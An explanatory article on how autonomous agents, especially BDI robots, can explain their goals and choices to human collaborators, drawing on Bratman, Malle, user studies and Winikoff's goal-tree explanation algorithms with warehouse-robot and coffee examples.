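# Goal-based explanation of autonomous agents' decisions to human collaborators

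## What a goal-based explanation is

A goal-based explanation accounts for what an autonomous agent did by saying what it was trying to achieve, or why it took up one goal and set another aside. An agent is a program or robot that perceives, decides and acts without step-by-step human direction. A goal is a state of the world that the agent is trying to bring about or maintain. The explanation is for a collaborator, a person who works with the agent and has to plan around what it does next. Collaborators who get no explanation tend to come up with their own. In their review *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) point out that people readily attribute mental states to robots, and so may settle on an explanation that doesn't match how the robot actually works.

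### One question, three answers

In an invented example, a warehouse robot carries parts from the stores to assembly stations. While carrying a bin of brackets to station 4, it turns round and drives to its charger. The worker at station 4 asks why.

One possible answer is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. Suppose a learned model picks the robot's next move from its sensor readings. SHAP or LIME, two widely used attribution methods, might then return these scores: battery voltage 0.61, distance to charger 0.22, weight of load 0.09, traffic in the aisle 0.03. The worker learns that the battery mattered most, but she can't tell whether the robot is going for a charge or a repair, or whether her brackets are still coming. An engineer might get more out of the same list, since a high score on an input that should be irrelevant would be a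 reason to look for a fault in the model.

A second answer comes from the robot's goal tree, a diagram of how a goal breaks down into subgoals and actions, with the conditions for each option. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses a version in which some goals require the agent to do everything listed beneath them, and others require it to choose one item whose condition holds. In the robot's tree, "drive to the charger" sits under "restore the battery", beside the alternative of a battery swap at the workbench. The robot could tell the worker, "I am going to the charger to restore my battery, because there was no spare at the bench." She can then predict that the robot will dock and stay docked for a while, and that it will probably wait if another robot is in the way. She could also help by finding a spare. But the message leaves out the delivery, because this part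 of the tree has no brackets.

The third answer cites a goal operation, a step that acts on the goals themselves: "I have suspended the delivery to station 4 in order to recharge, because my remaining charge would not cover the route. I will resume in about 25 minutes." Knowing this, the worker can start another job or walk over and take the bin. If station 4 is holding up the whole line, she can also tell her supervisor that the robot has its priorities wrong.

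All three answers could be true of the same robot at the same moment. The case for preferring the second and third is that they bear on what the worker has to decide, and there is some evidence that attribution does this badly when behaviour spans many steps. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution in two settings. On an ordinary classification task, SHAP and LIME ranked the features stably (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). With agents that run on large language models and work through multi-step tasks such as airline customer service, the same methods could show which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably show which constraint an agent had broken in a particular failed run. Checking the execution log against a list of behavioural criteria could identify the broken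 constraint. It also showed that agents lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

This counts against attribution on its own. It is weaker evidence for goal-based explanation, because the method that did better was checking the log, and nobody in the comparison was told what the agent was trying to do.

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a newer kind of attribution, which scores parts of an agent's history. The method finds the earlier steps that changed how likely the action was, then perturbs the text to find the sentences that mattered. In the warehouse, a method like this might pick out a log entry from the morning that records a missed charge. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, reports that the causal evidence often lies far from the behaviour in question, and that many unsafe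 behaviours have no single trigger. Knowing about the missed charge would be useful to the worker, but she would still have to work out what the robot was doing about it and what that meant for her brackets.

Researchers call these two approaches data-driven and goal-driven explainable AI. According to Anjomshoae and colleagues, data-driven work studies how the input data led an opaque machine-learning model to its decision, while goal-driven work concerns agents and robots that can explain their behaviour to a lay user. Winikoff still finds far more research on the data-driven side. The distinction depends more on what needs explaining than on the technology inside. The 2019 review counted some robots as goal-driven even though they use machine learning to update their picture of the user or their surroundings.

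### Beliefs, desires and intentions

An agent can cite its goals truthfully only if they are stored in a form its software can look up. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents meet this requirement because their programs contain explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (the goals and plans the agent has committed to). The distinction between desires and intentions comes from philosophy.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that an intention is not just some combination of desire and belief. On his account, people settle in advance what they will do, sometimes by picking one of several equally attractive options, and the plan then guides and coordinates their later actions in a way that desires alone would not. Intentions also have to fit together into a plan that could succeed if the person's beliefs are true. Someone who wants to play basketball and finish a paper today,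 but knows there is time for only one, can rationally want to do both but cannot rationally intend both.

Not all philosophers accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a rival view, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it and involves no separate mental state. BDI software follows Bratman's view by storing the commitment as a separate item.

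Bratman helped bring the idea into computing. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that deliberation takes time, and that the world may change while an agent deliberates. Plans reduce the amount of deliberation by giving the agent a definite problem to solve (how to get to the meeting, once it has decided to go) and by filtering out options that conflict with what it already intends. If the filter were absolute, the agent would keep to its plan even in an emergency. The design therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent suspends part of its plan and weighs it against the new option.

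The warehouse robot closely matches this description. Recharging now conflicts with its delivery plan, so the filter would normally discard that option without examining it. A low-battery condition in the override lets the option through, and only then does the robot compare it with continuing the delivery. The robot may still choose the delivery. "The battery fell below 20 percent" therefore explains why the robot reconsidered, but not why it then chose the charger. A full answer to the worker would need to explain both.

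Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set the design out as a program. Beliefs hold its information about the environment, desires its objectives and their priorities, and intentions the course of action it has currently chosen. The program then repeats one cycle:

1. It reads the queue of recent events and generates options.
2. It deliberates, selects some of the options and adds them to its intentions.
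3. It carries out an action, if one is due.
4. It takes in new events from outside.
5. It drops the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled, and those that have become impossible.

An agent can hold several intentions at once and suspend one until some condition holds, as with the delivery to station 4. The outline is much the same thirty years later. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe an agent that senses its surroundings, updates its beliefs to match, generates desires, filters these into intentions, and then acts. They add that in most implementations programmers write the plans beforehand and the agent chooses among them.

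Rao and Georgeff chose to store beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) separately partly because this helps when a system has to communicate with humans, though they thought a system could behave as if it had them without doing so. Their example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Its sequencing agent commits to a landing order and keeps to it until it believes that all the aircraft have landed, or no longer believes that the next one can make its assigned time. Because a shift in the wind does not by itself end this commitment, a flow controller could use the rule to understand why the order had stayed the same after one. A BDI agent's commitments can therefore explain why it keeps to a plan as well as why it changes one.

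*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) lists eighteen questions that a formal description of a BDI agent should answer, including which beliefs motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, what triggered the process that produced it, and when each state began and ended. The worker's "why?" involves most of these questions.

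Machine learning limits what a goal-based explanation can cover. Agiollo and Omicini survey agents in which a learned model performs part of the agent's cycle, often perception. If a neural network supplies the robot's belief that an aisle is blocked, the record can show that this belief led to a detour, but not why the network detected a blockage. Explaining the detection is a task for feature attribution.

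### Goal reasoning and its operations

Goal reasoning is an agent's ability to decide which goals to have, as well as how to achieve them. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes it as a continual process that may lead the agent to change its goals. Aha considers it worthwhile only when a human operator is not always available to redirect the agent, and when the designers cannot write down the right goal for every situation so that the agent can look it up. Both conditions apply to the unmanned underwater vehicles that Aha's group worked on, which may be out of contact for weeks.

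By this standard, a robot with a fixed rule to recharge when its battery falls below 20 percent barely reasons about its goals. It starts to when it must weigh its battery level against the urgency of the delivery, the queue at the charger and the chance that another robot could take the bin.

Michael Cox and his colleagues divide goal management into six operations. The definitions below follow *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2022), and the right-hand column applies them to the warehouse.

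| Operation | What the agent does | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Creates a new goal when it meets an unexpected problem | The charge falls faster than planned, and the robot creates the goal of recharging |
| Selection | Picks the goal to pursue now from all those on its agenda | The robot puts recharging ahead of the delivery |
| Change | Replaces a goal with a similar one, as close to the original as possible | Station 4 is closed off, and the robot heads for the rack beside it |
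| Monitoring | Tracks whether a goal is still relevant or necessary | The robot checks that station 4 still needs brackets |
| Delegation | Assigns a goal that it cannot achieve to another agent | The robot passes the delivery to a second robot |
| Achievement | Carries out the plan, then confirms that the goal state holds | The robot unloads the bin and confirms that it is in place |

The list does not include suspending a goal. In its terms, the robot formulated one goal and selected it over another, which stayed on the agenda. Aha, by contrast, has a separate step for deferring a goal. The vocabulary is therefore partly a matter of convention, and a message that uses it may need translating for people on the warehouse floor.

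The operations matter for explanation because an agent performs each one for a different kind of reason. Kondrakunta and colleagues generally rank crisis goals above self-preservation goals, and those above task goals. Recharging is self-preservation and delivering brackets is a task. If the robot cited this ranking, the worker could also predict that it will tend to put recharging ahead of ordinary deliveries, and responding to a fire ahead of both. Kondrakunta and colleagues also suggest that an agent whose resources won't cover enough of its goals (their threshold is 85 percent) should delegate before it tries anything else. Under that rule, the worker might hear that another robot was bringing her brackets, and she would have no reason to care about the charger.

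### Explaining to itself and explaining to others

The goal-reasoning literature uses the word "explanation" in a second sense. In goal-driven autonomy, a model in which an agent creates new goals when events depart from its expectations, an explanation is the agent's own hypothesis about the cause of the departure. In Aha's account, the agent produces it after detecting the discrepancy and before formulating a goal. This is an internal explanation, which the agent does not need to share with anyone. Suppose the robot expected 40 percent charge at this point in the shift and finds 18. It hypothesises that a dragging wheel is draining the battery, which helps it decide whether to only recharge or also request a repair.

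Anjomshoae and colleagues use the other sense, in which an explanation is a communicative act that an agent performs to increase someone else's knowledge of it. Explaining then has three phases: generating the explanation, deciding what to pass on and how to present it, and finding out how well the person understood. An internal explanation needs only the first. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) lists both kinds as techniques for generating explanations, so a program that diagnoses surprises for its own use appears next to one that reports its beliefs and goals to people.

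The robot's internal explanation can be false even when the explanation it gives a person is faithful, meaning that it cites what actually produced the behaviour. If the wheel is sound and the battery is just old, the robot has misdiagnosed the fault. The message "I am recharging early because I took a wheel to be dragging" is still faithful, and a mechanic who knows the wheel is fine can correct the robot. An agent could also diagnose the fault perfectly without explaining anything to its collaborator, so when a paper reports that an agent "generates explanations", it is worth checking whether any person received one.

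### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) named and specified the communicated kind of explanation in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. They define explainable agency as an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that led to them. One of their motivating cases resembles the warehouse example. In it, a military robot abandons a high-priority goal for another, and its commander asks for a justification.

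Langley and colleagues require an agent to have four abilities. It must explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each. It must report what it did, at a level of detail that suits the listener, and relate its actions to its goals and plans. It must explain how it adapted when events departed from the plan, and be able to discuss what it would have done in other circumstances. Finally, it must put all of this in terms people find familiar, which Langley and colleagues take to be beliefs, goals and activities. In 2017 they knew of no system that had all four abilities.

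To give goal-based explanations, an agent needs a way to represent its choices and the criteria behind them, a memory of the states, actions and values it considered at the time, and a way to retrieve the relevant part when someone asks. The memory is probably the most demanding requirement. To answer "why didn't you deliver first and charge afterwards?", a robot must have stored the option it rejected and its reason for rejecting it. If it logged only its movements, it would have to reconstruct the reason afterwards.

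For evaluation, Langley and colleagues suggest asking people to rate the agent's answers and their trust in the agent. They also suggest a more objective measure, which is whether people who have dealt with the agent can predict what it will do in new situations. The two kinds of measure may not agree. Sado and colleagues cite an experiment in which the explanations users considered good were not the ones that helped them.

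Langley and colleagues' specification assumes a debriefing, in which an agent has carried out its instructions with little or no interaction and then explains what it did. The worker at station 4 asks in the middle of the job, and needs a short answer while there is still time to fetch the brackets. In either setting, the requirement to use familiar terms is based on the claim that people expect to hear about beliefs and goals when they ask why. That claim comes from psychology, particularly Bertram Malle's theory of the reasons people give for what they do.

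## How people explain actions, their own and robots'

Malle developed his theory to describe how people explain what other people do. One reason to think it might extend to machines is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that the best way to predict a complex system is often to treat it as a rational agent.

### Dennett's three stances

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, recount Dennett's example of a person trying to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. A player taking the physical stance would predict the next move from the state of the machine's parts and the laws of nature, but there are far too many variables. A player taking the design stance would use her knowledge of the program to follow its instructions through to the next move, but Dennett thought the best chess computers were already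 too complex for even their designers to do this. The player's best hope is the intentional stance, in which she assumes that the computer is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given the position and the rules, and predicts the move that would serve those aims.

Each stance gives a different explanation of why the warehouse robot left its delivery:

- Physical: "Current flowed to the motors and turned the wheels."
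- Design: "Its program considers recharging whenever the battery falls below 20 percent."
- Intentional: "It wanted to recharge before its battery ran out."

The worker at station 4 can't see the code or the wiring, so the intentional explanation is the only one she could come up with herself. The other two would probably be more useful to a mechanic whose robot keeps driving to the charger when its battery is full, because the intentional stance assumes that the agent is acting sensibly.

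### Malle's framework

*People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) describes a shared conceptual framework that guides how people notice, explain and try to control behaviour. Its main distinction is between intentional and unintentional behaviour. Thellman and colleagues summarise research by Malle and Joshua Knobe showing that people call a behaviour intentional only if the person desired an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to act, had the skill to do so, and was aware of what they were doing.

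People explain unintentional behaviour by its causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on explanation, describes three further ways to explain intentional behaviour. People can give the agent's reasons, the causal history of those reasons, or the enabling factors that let the action succeed. Reasons can be desires, beliefs or valuings. The examples below are invented.

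| Explanation | What it cites | A worker | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | What produced an unintentional behaviour | "She slipped because the floor was wet." | "It skidded because the floor was wet." |
| Reason: desire | The outcome the agent was after | "She went to the stores to get brackets." | "It went to the charger to restore its battery." |
| Reason: belief | What the agent took to be true | "She went because she thought the robot had broken down." | "It went because it had found no spare at the bench." |
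| Reason: valuing | A liking or preference | "She went because she likes the walk." | "It went because it prefers charging to a battery swap." |
| Causal history of reasons | Something behind the reasons that is not itself a reason | "She went because she is impatient." | "It went because its designers made it cautious." |
| Enabling factor | What allowed the action to succeed | "She got there in time because the aisle was clear." | "It reached the charger because the aisle was clear." |

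A goal-based explanation usually gives a desire reason, while a belief-based explanation gives a belief reason, which is something the agent took to be true when it acted. Valuings are less familiar. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, follows Malle in treating them as a third kind of reason and includes them in an algorithm that explains an agent's choices.

Knobe and Malle distinguish a reason from its causal history with the example of Jessie, a tyrannical mother who punishes her son for breaking a window. Jessie might have thought, "My son broke the window, so I should punish him," but not, "I am a tyrant, so I should punish him." Her character may well explain the punishment, but only by explaining why she saw the broken window as a reason to punish him. Traditional attribution theory would miss this difference. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries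 in Explanations of Behavior*, describe that theory as sorting explanations by whether they cite the person's dispositions or the situation.

Malle also claims that observers can usually infer a person's goal from an action more easily than the belief behind it. If a worker walks to the stores and comes back with brackets, anyone watching can tell that she wanted brackets, but not whether she had forgotten about the delivery, heard that the aisle was blocked, or thought the robot had broken down. Actions have typical purposes that most people know, whereas beliefs depend on what a particular person has seen and heard.

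Observers look for goals first, so an agent's goal-based explanation should be easy to understand. But the observer may already have worked the goal out. A worker who sees the robot dock learns nothing from "to recharge", but a good deal from "there was no spare at the bench". Working out the goal also depends on recognising the action. When a robot stops in an empty aisle for no visible reason, its goal may be as obscure as its beliefs.

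### How people explain what robots do

Maartje de Graaf and Malle applied the framework to robots in 2019 by comparing how people explain robot and human behaviour. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf cite that study and the 2017 study by Thellman and colleagues as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots and humans.

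In the 2017 study, 90 Swedish-speaking university students looked at pictures and short descriptions of eight behaviours in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor, burning a cake and lying about having cooked dinner. The actor was a person for 47 students and a humanoid robot for 43. They rated how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible they found seven types of explanation, including goals, dispositions and uncontrollable events. The two groups gave substantially similar ratings, although they differed systematically on goals and dispositions. The students agreed with one another about the robot almost as much as about the person. Because the researchers supplied the explanations, the results are evidence about which ones people will accept.

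In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots: Toyota's HSR, which looks like a machine with an arm, the small humanoid Nao, or the very lifelike Nadine. Each participant then wrote the explanations they would expect that robot to give for ten household actions. Most of the 1,800 explanations credited the robot with some mental capacity, usually perceiving, wanting or thinking. The share was 64 percent for the HSR, 72 percent for Nao and 74 percent for Nadine. The correlation with human-like appearance was weak (0.18), and Kopecka and Such describe the study as exploratory.

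These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers coded the answers. They counted "The fridge was empty" as crediting the robot with perception, because the robot would have had to perceive the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" as crediting it with a desire. Someone could write either sentence without thinking about the robot's mind. Most of the remaining answers cited the robot's programming, an instruction from the user, a regular routine, or sensors and connected devices. Only two of the 1,800 mentioned an alternative the robot had passed over.

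Only four mentioned a feeling. Emotion was much more common in Kaptein's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (2020), which used very different material. Online participants watched films of either a humanoid robot or a human actor coping with a distressing situation, then typed an explanation of the behaviour. They used emotions to explain both, and although they did so significantly less for the robot, the difference was very small. How emotional an explanation was also varied with the coping style the viewer recognised in the human actor, but Kaptein did not find this for the robot.

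Both results can be right. The household actions, such as watering a plant, gave people little reason to be upset, so explaining them may not have required emotion words. The tasks also differed, because Kaptein asked viewers for their own explanation, while Kopecka and Such asked what the robot would say. People may describe a robot as distressed without expecting it to describe itself that way.

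### Purpose in explanations of self-driving cars

The studies so far used robots with a body, and often a face. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead used a blue car seen from above. In their first study, 54 people each watched short animations of seven out of 14 driving scenarios. For each one, they were asked to describe what the car did, explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (the "teleological", or purpose-based, prompt), explain how the situation influenced it ("mechanistic"), and suggest changes that would make it act differently ("counterfactual"). Half the participants read that the car was self-driving.

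People often mentioned a purpose even when asked only for a description. Of 361 descriptions, 138 (38 percent) contained a phrase such as "in order to" or "to let". The count is generous because it includes "have to" and "need to". Participants may also have mentioned purposes because Gyevnar and colleagues had told them where the car was going.

In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 answers to the remaining three prompts. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings for detail, completeness and satisfaction into one quality score. Answers to the teleological prompt scored slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual one (a coefficient of 0.09), but so did answers to the mechanistic prompt (0.10). Asking for purpose therefore had no advantage over asking what influenced the car. Across all three prompts, the best predictor of quality was how far the rater thought an explanation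 addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions, which is better evidence for purpose. But the same person gave both ratings, so a good general impression of an explanation could have raised both, and 73 percent of explanations contained at least two of the modes.

Whether the writer thought the car was self-driving made no detectable difference to the quality of the explanation or to how much purpose raters saw in it, and Bayes factors of 0.02 favoured there being no difference. People therefore seem to write about a self-driving car much as they write about a human driver. The study did not test whether readers want the same from both, because the rating questions always called the car self-driving.

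### Should agents explain themselves the same way?

Winikoff and colleagues note that people use beliefs, desires and valuings to explain their own behaviour, and that there is evidence they use such concepts for robots as well. They argue that an agent should therefore be easier to understand if it explains itself in these familiar terms. Thellman and de Graaf likewise want robots to explain intentional actions by giving reasons, in the language of beliefs and desires. Miller reports de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the same framework. Miller concludes, more modestly, that models of human explanation are a good place to start.

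The studies above support the premise fairly well but provide less evidence for the conclusion, because their participants wrote or rated explanations and never worked with the robot afterwards. Kopecka and Such point out that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would prefer or find most useful. Borrowing from human conversation also poses a problem. When one person tells another "I thought you'd gone home", the listener infers the rest from experience with people. A listener who does the same with a robot may assume it has abilities that it lacks.

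This happened in an experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, who showed 155 people a video of a person trying to trick a Pepper robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen percent attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly act on beliefs about the things around them and have no working understanding of what people think. The people who made this mistake were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task.

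The main objection to mental vocabulary is that words like "believe" and "want" suggest a mind, or at least a competence, that the agent doesn't have. The experiment supports the worry about competence, but it doesn't show that the vocabulary is to blame, because the participants were interpreting behaviour they had watched. Taking "believe" out of a robot's messages might not prevent the mistake, although leaving it in could make it worse.

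One reply is that people can use these words without taking them literally. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that on Dennett's account, people can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking that those beliefs really exist. Thellman and colleagues compare this to watching a Donald Duck film, where viewers understand that Donald is angry with the chipmunks without believing that he exists. Datteri also notes that few studies of human-robot interaction have set out to ask whether people believe that robots have minds, so it is hard to say how often people treat robots this way. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, accepts that artificial agents lack genuine mental states, but considers it ethical for people to attribute intentions to them as long as it is clear that the agents are artificial.

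These replies address the worry about minds better than the worry about competence. The worker could treat the robot's beliefs as a convenient fiction and still assume, when it tells her "I know you need the brackets", that it understands what she needs them for. It would help if the robot were more specific. A BDI agent can report what its stored belief contains and where it came from, such as "The scanner at the bench registered no spare battery." Kopecka and Such similarly suggest that robots could use less human-like explanations where people are likely to overestimate them.

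Goal-based explanations only work if they match the robot's actual reasoning. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, which examines robots that model their users' mental states, concludes that existing methods rarely check whether they do. Without that check, familiar words could make a false explanation more convincing.

Measuring the effect of wording alone requires keeping the behaviour the same. In *A mentalistic interface for probing folk psychological attribution*, Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) built a platform where a large language model describes the same actions of a simulated robot in mentalistic, teleological or mechanistic terms. For the warehouse robot, the three versions might be "I thought the aisle was blocked", "I took the detour to reach station 4" and "The scanner returned an obstacle and the planner computed a new route".

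### Do adults explain by mental states or by facts?

Some philosophers and developmental psychologists doubt that people normally explain actions by mental states. On their teleological account, which Peters (2019) sets out and criticises in *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action*, people cite facts that make the action a good way to reach a worthwhile goal. For example, a baker gets up at three because the bread has to be ready by seven. The explanation need not mention what the baker believes or wants. It still involves a goal, but the explainer can treat that goal as something worth achieving without thinking of it as a state of the baker's mind.

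The account draws on experiments with young children. A child watches someone put an object in a box and leave the room, and then a second person moves it to another box. When asked where the first person will look for it on returning, three-year-olds choose the box it is in now, while children from about four choose the box where the person wrongly believes it to be. Children seem to understand what a person wants before they understand that someone can hold a false belief, which fits Malle's claim that goals are easier to infer.

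Peters replies that adults need not still explain actions as three-year-olds do, and that when adults cite facts they are using shorthand. "She is running because that's the way to catch the train" is a perfectly good explanation, but it no longer works if the speaker adds "but she doesn't believe it". This is a good argument that the explanation depends on her belief. It is less clear that people think about the belief each time they give such an explanation. The robot studies don't settle the matter either, since "The fridge was empty" fits both accounts.

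An agent can often avoid the dispute by stating facts and a goal, as in "There is no spare at the bench, so I am going to the charger to restore my battery." But if a spare was behind a toolbox, the first half of that message is false. "I found no spare at the bench" would still be true, just as the robot's message about the dragging wheel was faithful even though nothing was wrong with the wheel.

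## Explaining an action from the agent's goal tree

A BDI agent can assemble a message such as "I found no spare at the bench, so I am going to the charger" from its goal tree and a trace, which is a log of what it did and in what order. Researchers have proposed several methods, which differ mainly in how much of the tree they report and how much the listener has to specify.

### The parts of a goal tree

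Winikoff defines the tree recursively, so that every branch is itself a smaller tree:

```
Tree   =  an action, with a precondition and a postcondition
          or a goal, with a type and one or more branches
Branch =  a condition, and a Tree
Type   =  all, seq, one, sone or xone
```

An action is something the agent can do directly. Its precondition has to hold before it starts, and its postcondition holds once it has succeeded. A goal's type determines what the agent does with the branches below it:

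- **all**: it does every branch, in any order.
- **seq**: it does every branch, in the order listed.
- **one**: it chooses any branch whose condition holds.
- **sone**: it goes down the list and takes the first branch whose condition holds.
- **xone**: it takes the only branch whose condition holds, because the designer has made sure that no two can hold at once.

The last three types all describe a choice, and an agent might behave identically under any of them, but Winikoff separates them because they need different explanations. If the warehouse robot's goal "restore the battery" is a *sone* with the battery swap listed first, then "there was no spare at the bench" fully explains why it went to the charger. If the goal is a *one*, the robot may have gone to the charger even though a spare was available, and the explanation has to cover that too.

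The standard example in this literature is an agent that wants coffee at a university. In simplified form, its tree looks like this:

```
Get coffee (one)
  if a staff card is available:  Get kitchen coffee (seq)
      Get a staff card (one)
          if it has its own card:       Get own card
          if a colleague is available:  Get colleague's card
      Go to the kitchen
      Get coffee from the machine
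  if Ann is in her office:       Get office coffee (seq)
      Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee
  if it has money:               Get shop coffee (seq)
      Go to the shop, pay, get coffee
```

The kitchen coffee is free but bad, Ann's is free and decent, and the shop's is good but expensive.

### Fixed rules

The simplest way to explain an action is to always cite the same part of the tree. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, 2010) compares five such rules for virtual characters in training simulations, including firefighters and a cook. The table applies the rules to a cook who cycles to the shop. The cook's goals are based on the paper's example, but the beliefs and the next step are invented.

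| Rule | What it cites | "I am cycling to the shop because..." |
|---|---|---|
| G+1 | The goal directly above the action | "I want to go to the shop." |
| G+2 | The goal two levels up | "I want to buy ingredients." |
| B+1 | The belief that enabled the action | "My bicycle is here." |
| B+2 | The belief one level higher | "We are out of eggs." |
| Gnext | The goal or action that comes next | "I then want to pick up the eggs." |

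Based on three small user studies, Harbers and colleagues recommend citing both G+1 and B+1 by default. When the agent chose the action from several options, they recommend replacing G+1 with G+2, because G+1 often just repeats the action, as it does here. They also suggest adding Gnext to the default when the action has an *all* relation to its goal and that goal is a step in a sequence.

These rules require little computation and keep the answer short. But they select factors by position, so they miss relevant factors in other positions. If the cook also had a car, none of the five answers would explain why she cycled instead of driving. Nor could they mention that she tried to drive and the car wouldn't start. Winikoff and Sidorenko also found evidence, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, that explanations with a single factor are too short.

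### A general algorithm

Winikoff and colleagues (2021) replaced the fixed positions with an algorithm that searches the tree for everything that contributed to the action. Its inputs are the question ("why did you do X?"), the tree and the trace. Its output is a set of factors, which a second algorithm turns into English. The search works roughly as follows:

1. **Check the question.** If X is not in the trace, the answer is that the agent didn't do it.
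2. **Collect desires.** Go up from X to the top of the tree and keep each goal on the way, except those where the agent had to choose one branch. "I wanted coffee" is less informative than "I wanted kitchen coffee", which already implies it.
3. **Collect the beliefs that made X possible.** These are the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, plus the conditions on the branches that led to X. Leave out any precondition that an earlier step brought about. An agent that has walked to the shop doesn't need to explain that it was at the shop.
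4. **Collect the beliefs that ruled out alternatives.** At each choice on the way to X, find the options whose conditions failed. For a *sone*, only the options listed before the chosen one count. For an *xone*, none do, since the condition that held already implies that the others failed.
5. **Collect valuings.** At each *one*, find the options that were available but not taken, and report that the agent preferred the option it took.
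6. **Add links to later actions.** If X brought about something that a later action needed, report that. The agent went to the kitchen because it had to be there to get the coffee.
7. **Add failed attempts.** If the agent tried another option first and it failed, report the attempt, and leave the failed branch out of the other steps.

The last step depends on how BDI agents recover from failure. When an action fails, so does the sequence it belongs to, and the failure passes up the tree until it reaches a choice with another option left. In an example from Winikoff and colleagues, a visiting academic called Jo walks to Ann's office for coffee, finds she has left for a meeting, and goes to the shop instead. If asked why, Jo can answer that he had money, prefers good coffee to bad, and had already tried and failed to get coffee from Ann. If he left out the failed attempt, his visit to her office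 would make no sense to someone who had watched him.

Suppose the agent got its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. For the question "Why did you get your own card?", Winikoff's 2026 version of the algorithm, which omits links and failed attempts, returns six factors. The right-hand column shows which of them remain for the question "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

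| Factor | Why the algorithm includes it | Kept in the second answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: I wanted kitchen coffee | It is a goal above the action | No |
| Belief: I had my own card | The action requires it | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card was available | The kitchen option requires it | No |
| Belief: Ann was not in her office | It ruled out office coffee | No |
| Valuing: I preferred my own card to a colleague's | A colleague's card was available | Yes |
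| Valuing: I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The agent had money for the shop | No |

The two valuings need more scrutiny than the other factors. The beliefs are in the agent's records, but step 5 infers a preference from the agent's choice of one available option over another. That inference is sound if the agent compared the options by how good they were, but often it does not. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) note in *No Pizza for You* that the choice between plans is often left to the programmer, who may list them in order of priority in a file. An agent that takes the first applicable plan in a file has not preferred its own card to a colleague's in any sense that a listener would recognise, so a message claiming that it did would not be faithful.

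The designer can avoid this problem by labelling the choice *sone*, which means taking the first option that works. The algorithm gives no valuings for a *sone*, so the explanation would correctly include only the fact that the earlier options were unavailable. If the designer labels the same choice *one*, the agent behaves the same way, but the explanation may include a preference that the agent never had.

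Where an agent does compare its options, its explanation can be more detailed. In the tree that Winikoff and colleagues use, each way of getting coffee is annotated with its quality, cost and distance, and these factors are ranked by how much they matter. The agent can then say that it chose the shop because the shop has the best coffee and quality matters most, or that it chose the kitchen, despite the worse coffee, because the kitchen was closer and cheaper.

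### "Instead of what?"

The second coffee question is contrastive, meaning it asks why the agent did one thing instead of another (the foil). Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full explanation. The algorithm drops any factor that would have applied equally to the foil, because that factor can't explain why the agent did something else.

To find these factors, the algorithm locates the lowest point in the tree that lies above both actions, which is where the agent chose between them. For the two cards, this is "Get a staff card". The algorithm drops everything above this point because it is common to both actions. Whichever card the agent took, it would have wanted kitchen coffee and Ann would have been out. The algorithm keeps the action's precondition, the goals and conditions that apply only to the agent's side of the split, and the valuings and failed conditions from the split downwards.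 For the coffee agent, the remaining factors are that it had its own card and that it preferred using that card to borrowing one.

How much the filter removes depends on how far apart the two actions are in the tree. Suppose the person asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" The agent made the relevant choice at the top of the tree, so Winikoff's rules give all six factors again. Two of them, that Ann was out and that the agent would rather not borrow a card, have little to do with the question. They are included because the rules keep every failed condition and valuing on the agent's side of the split, whether or not it bears on the foil.

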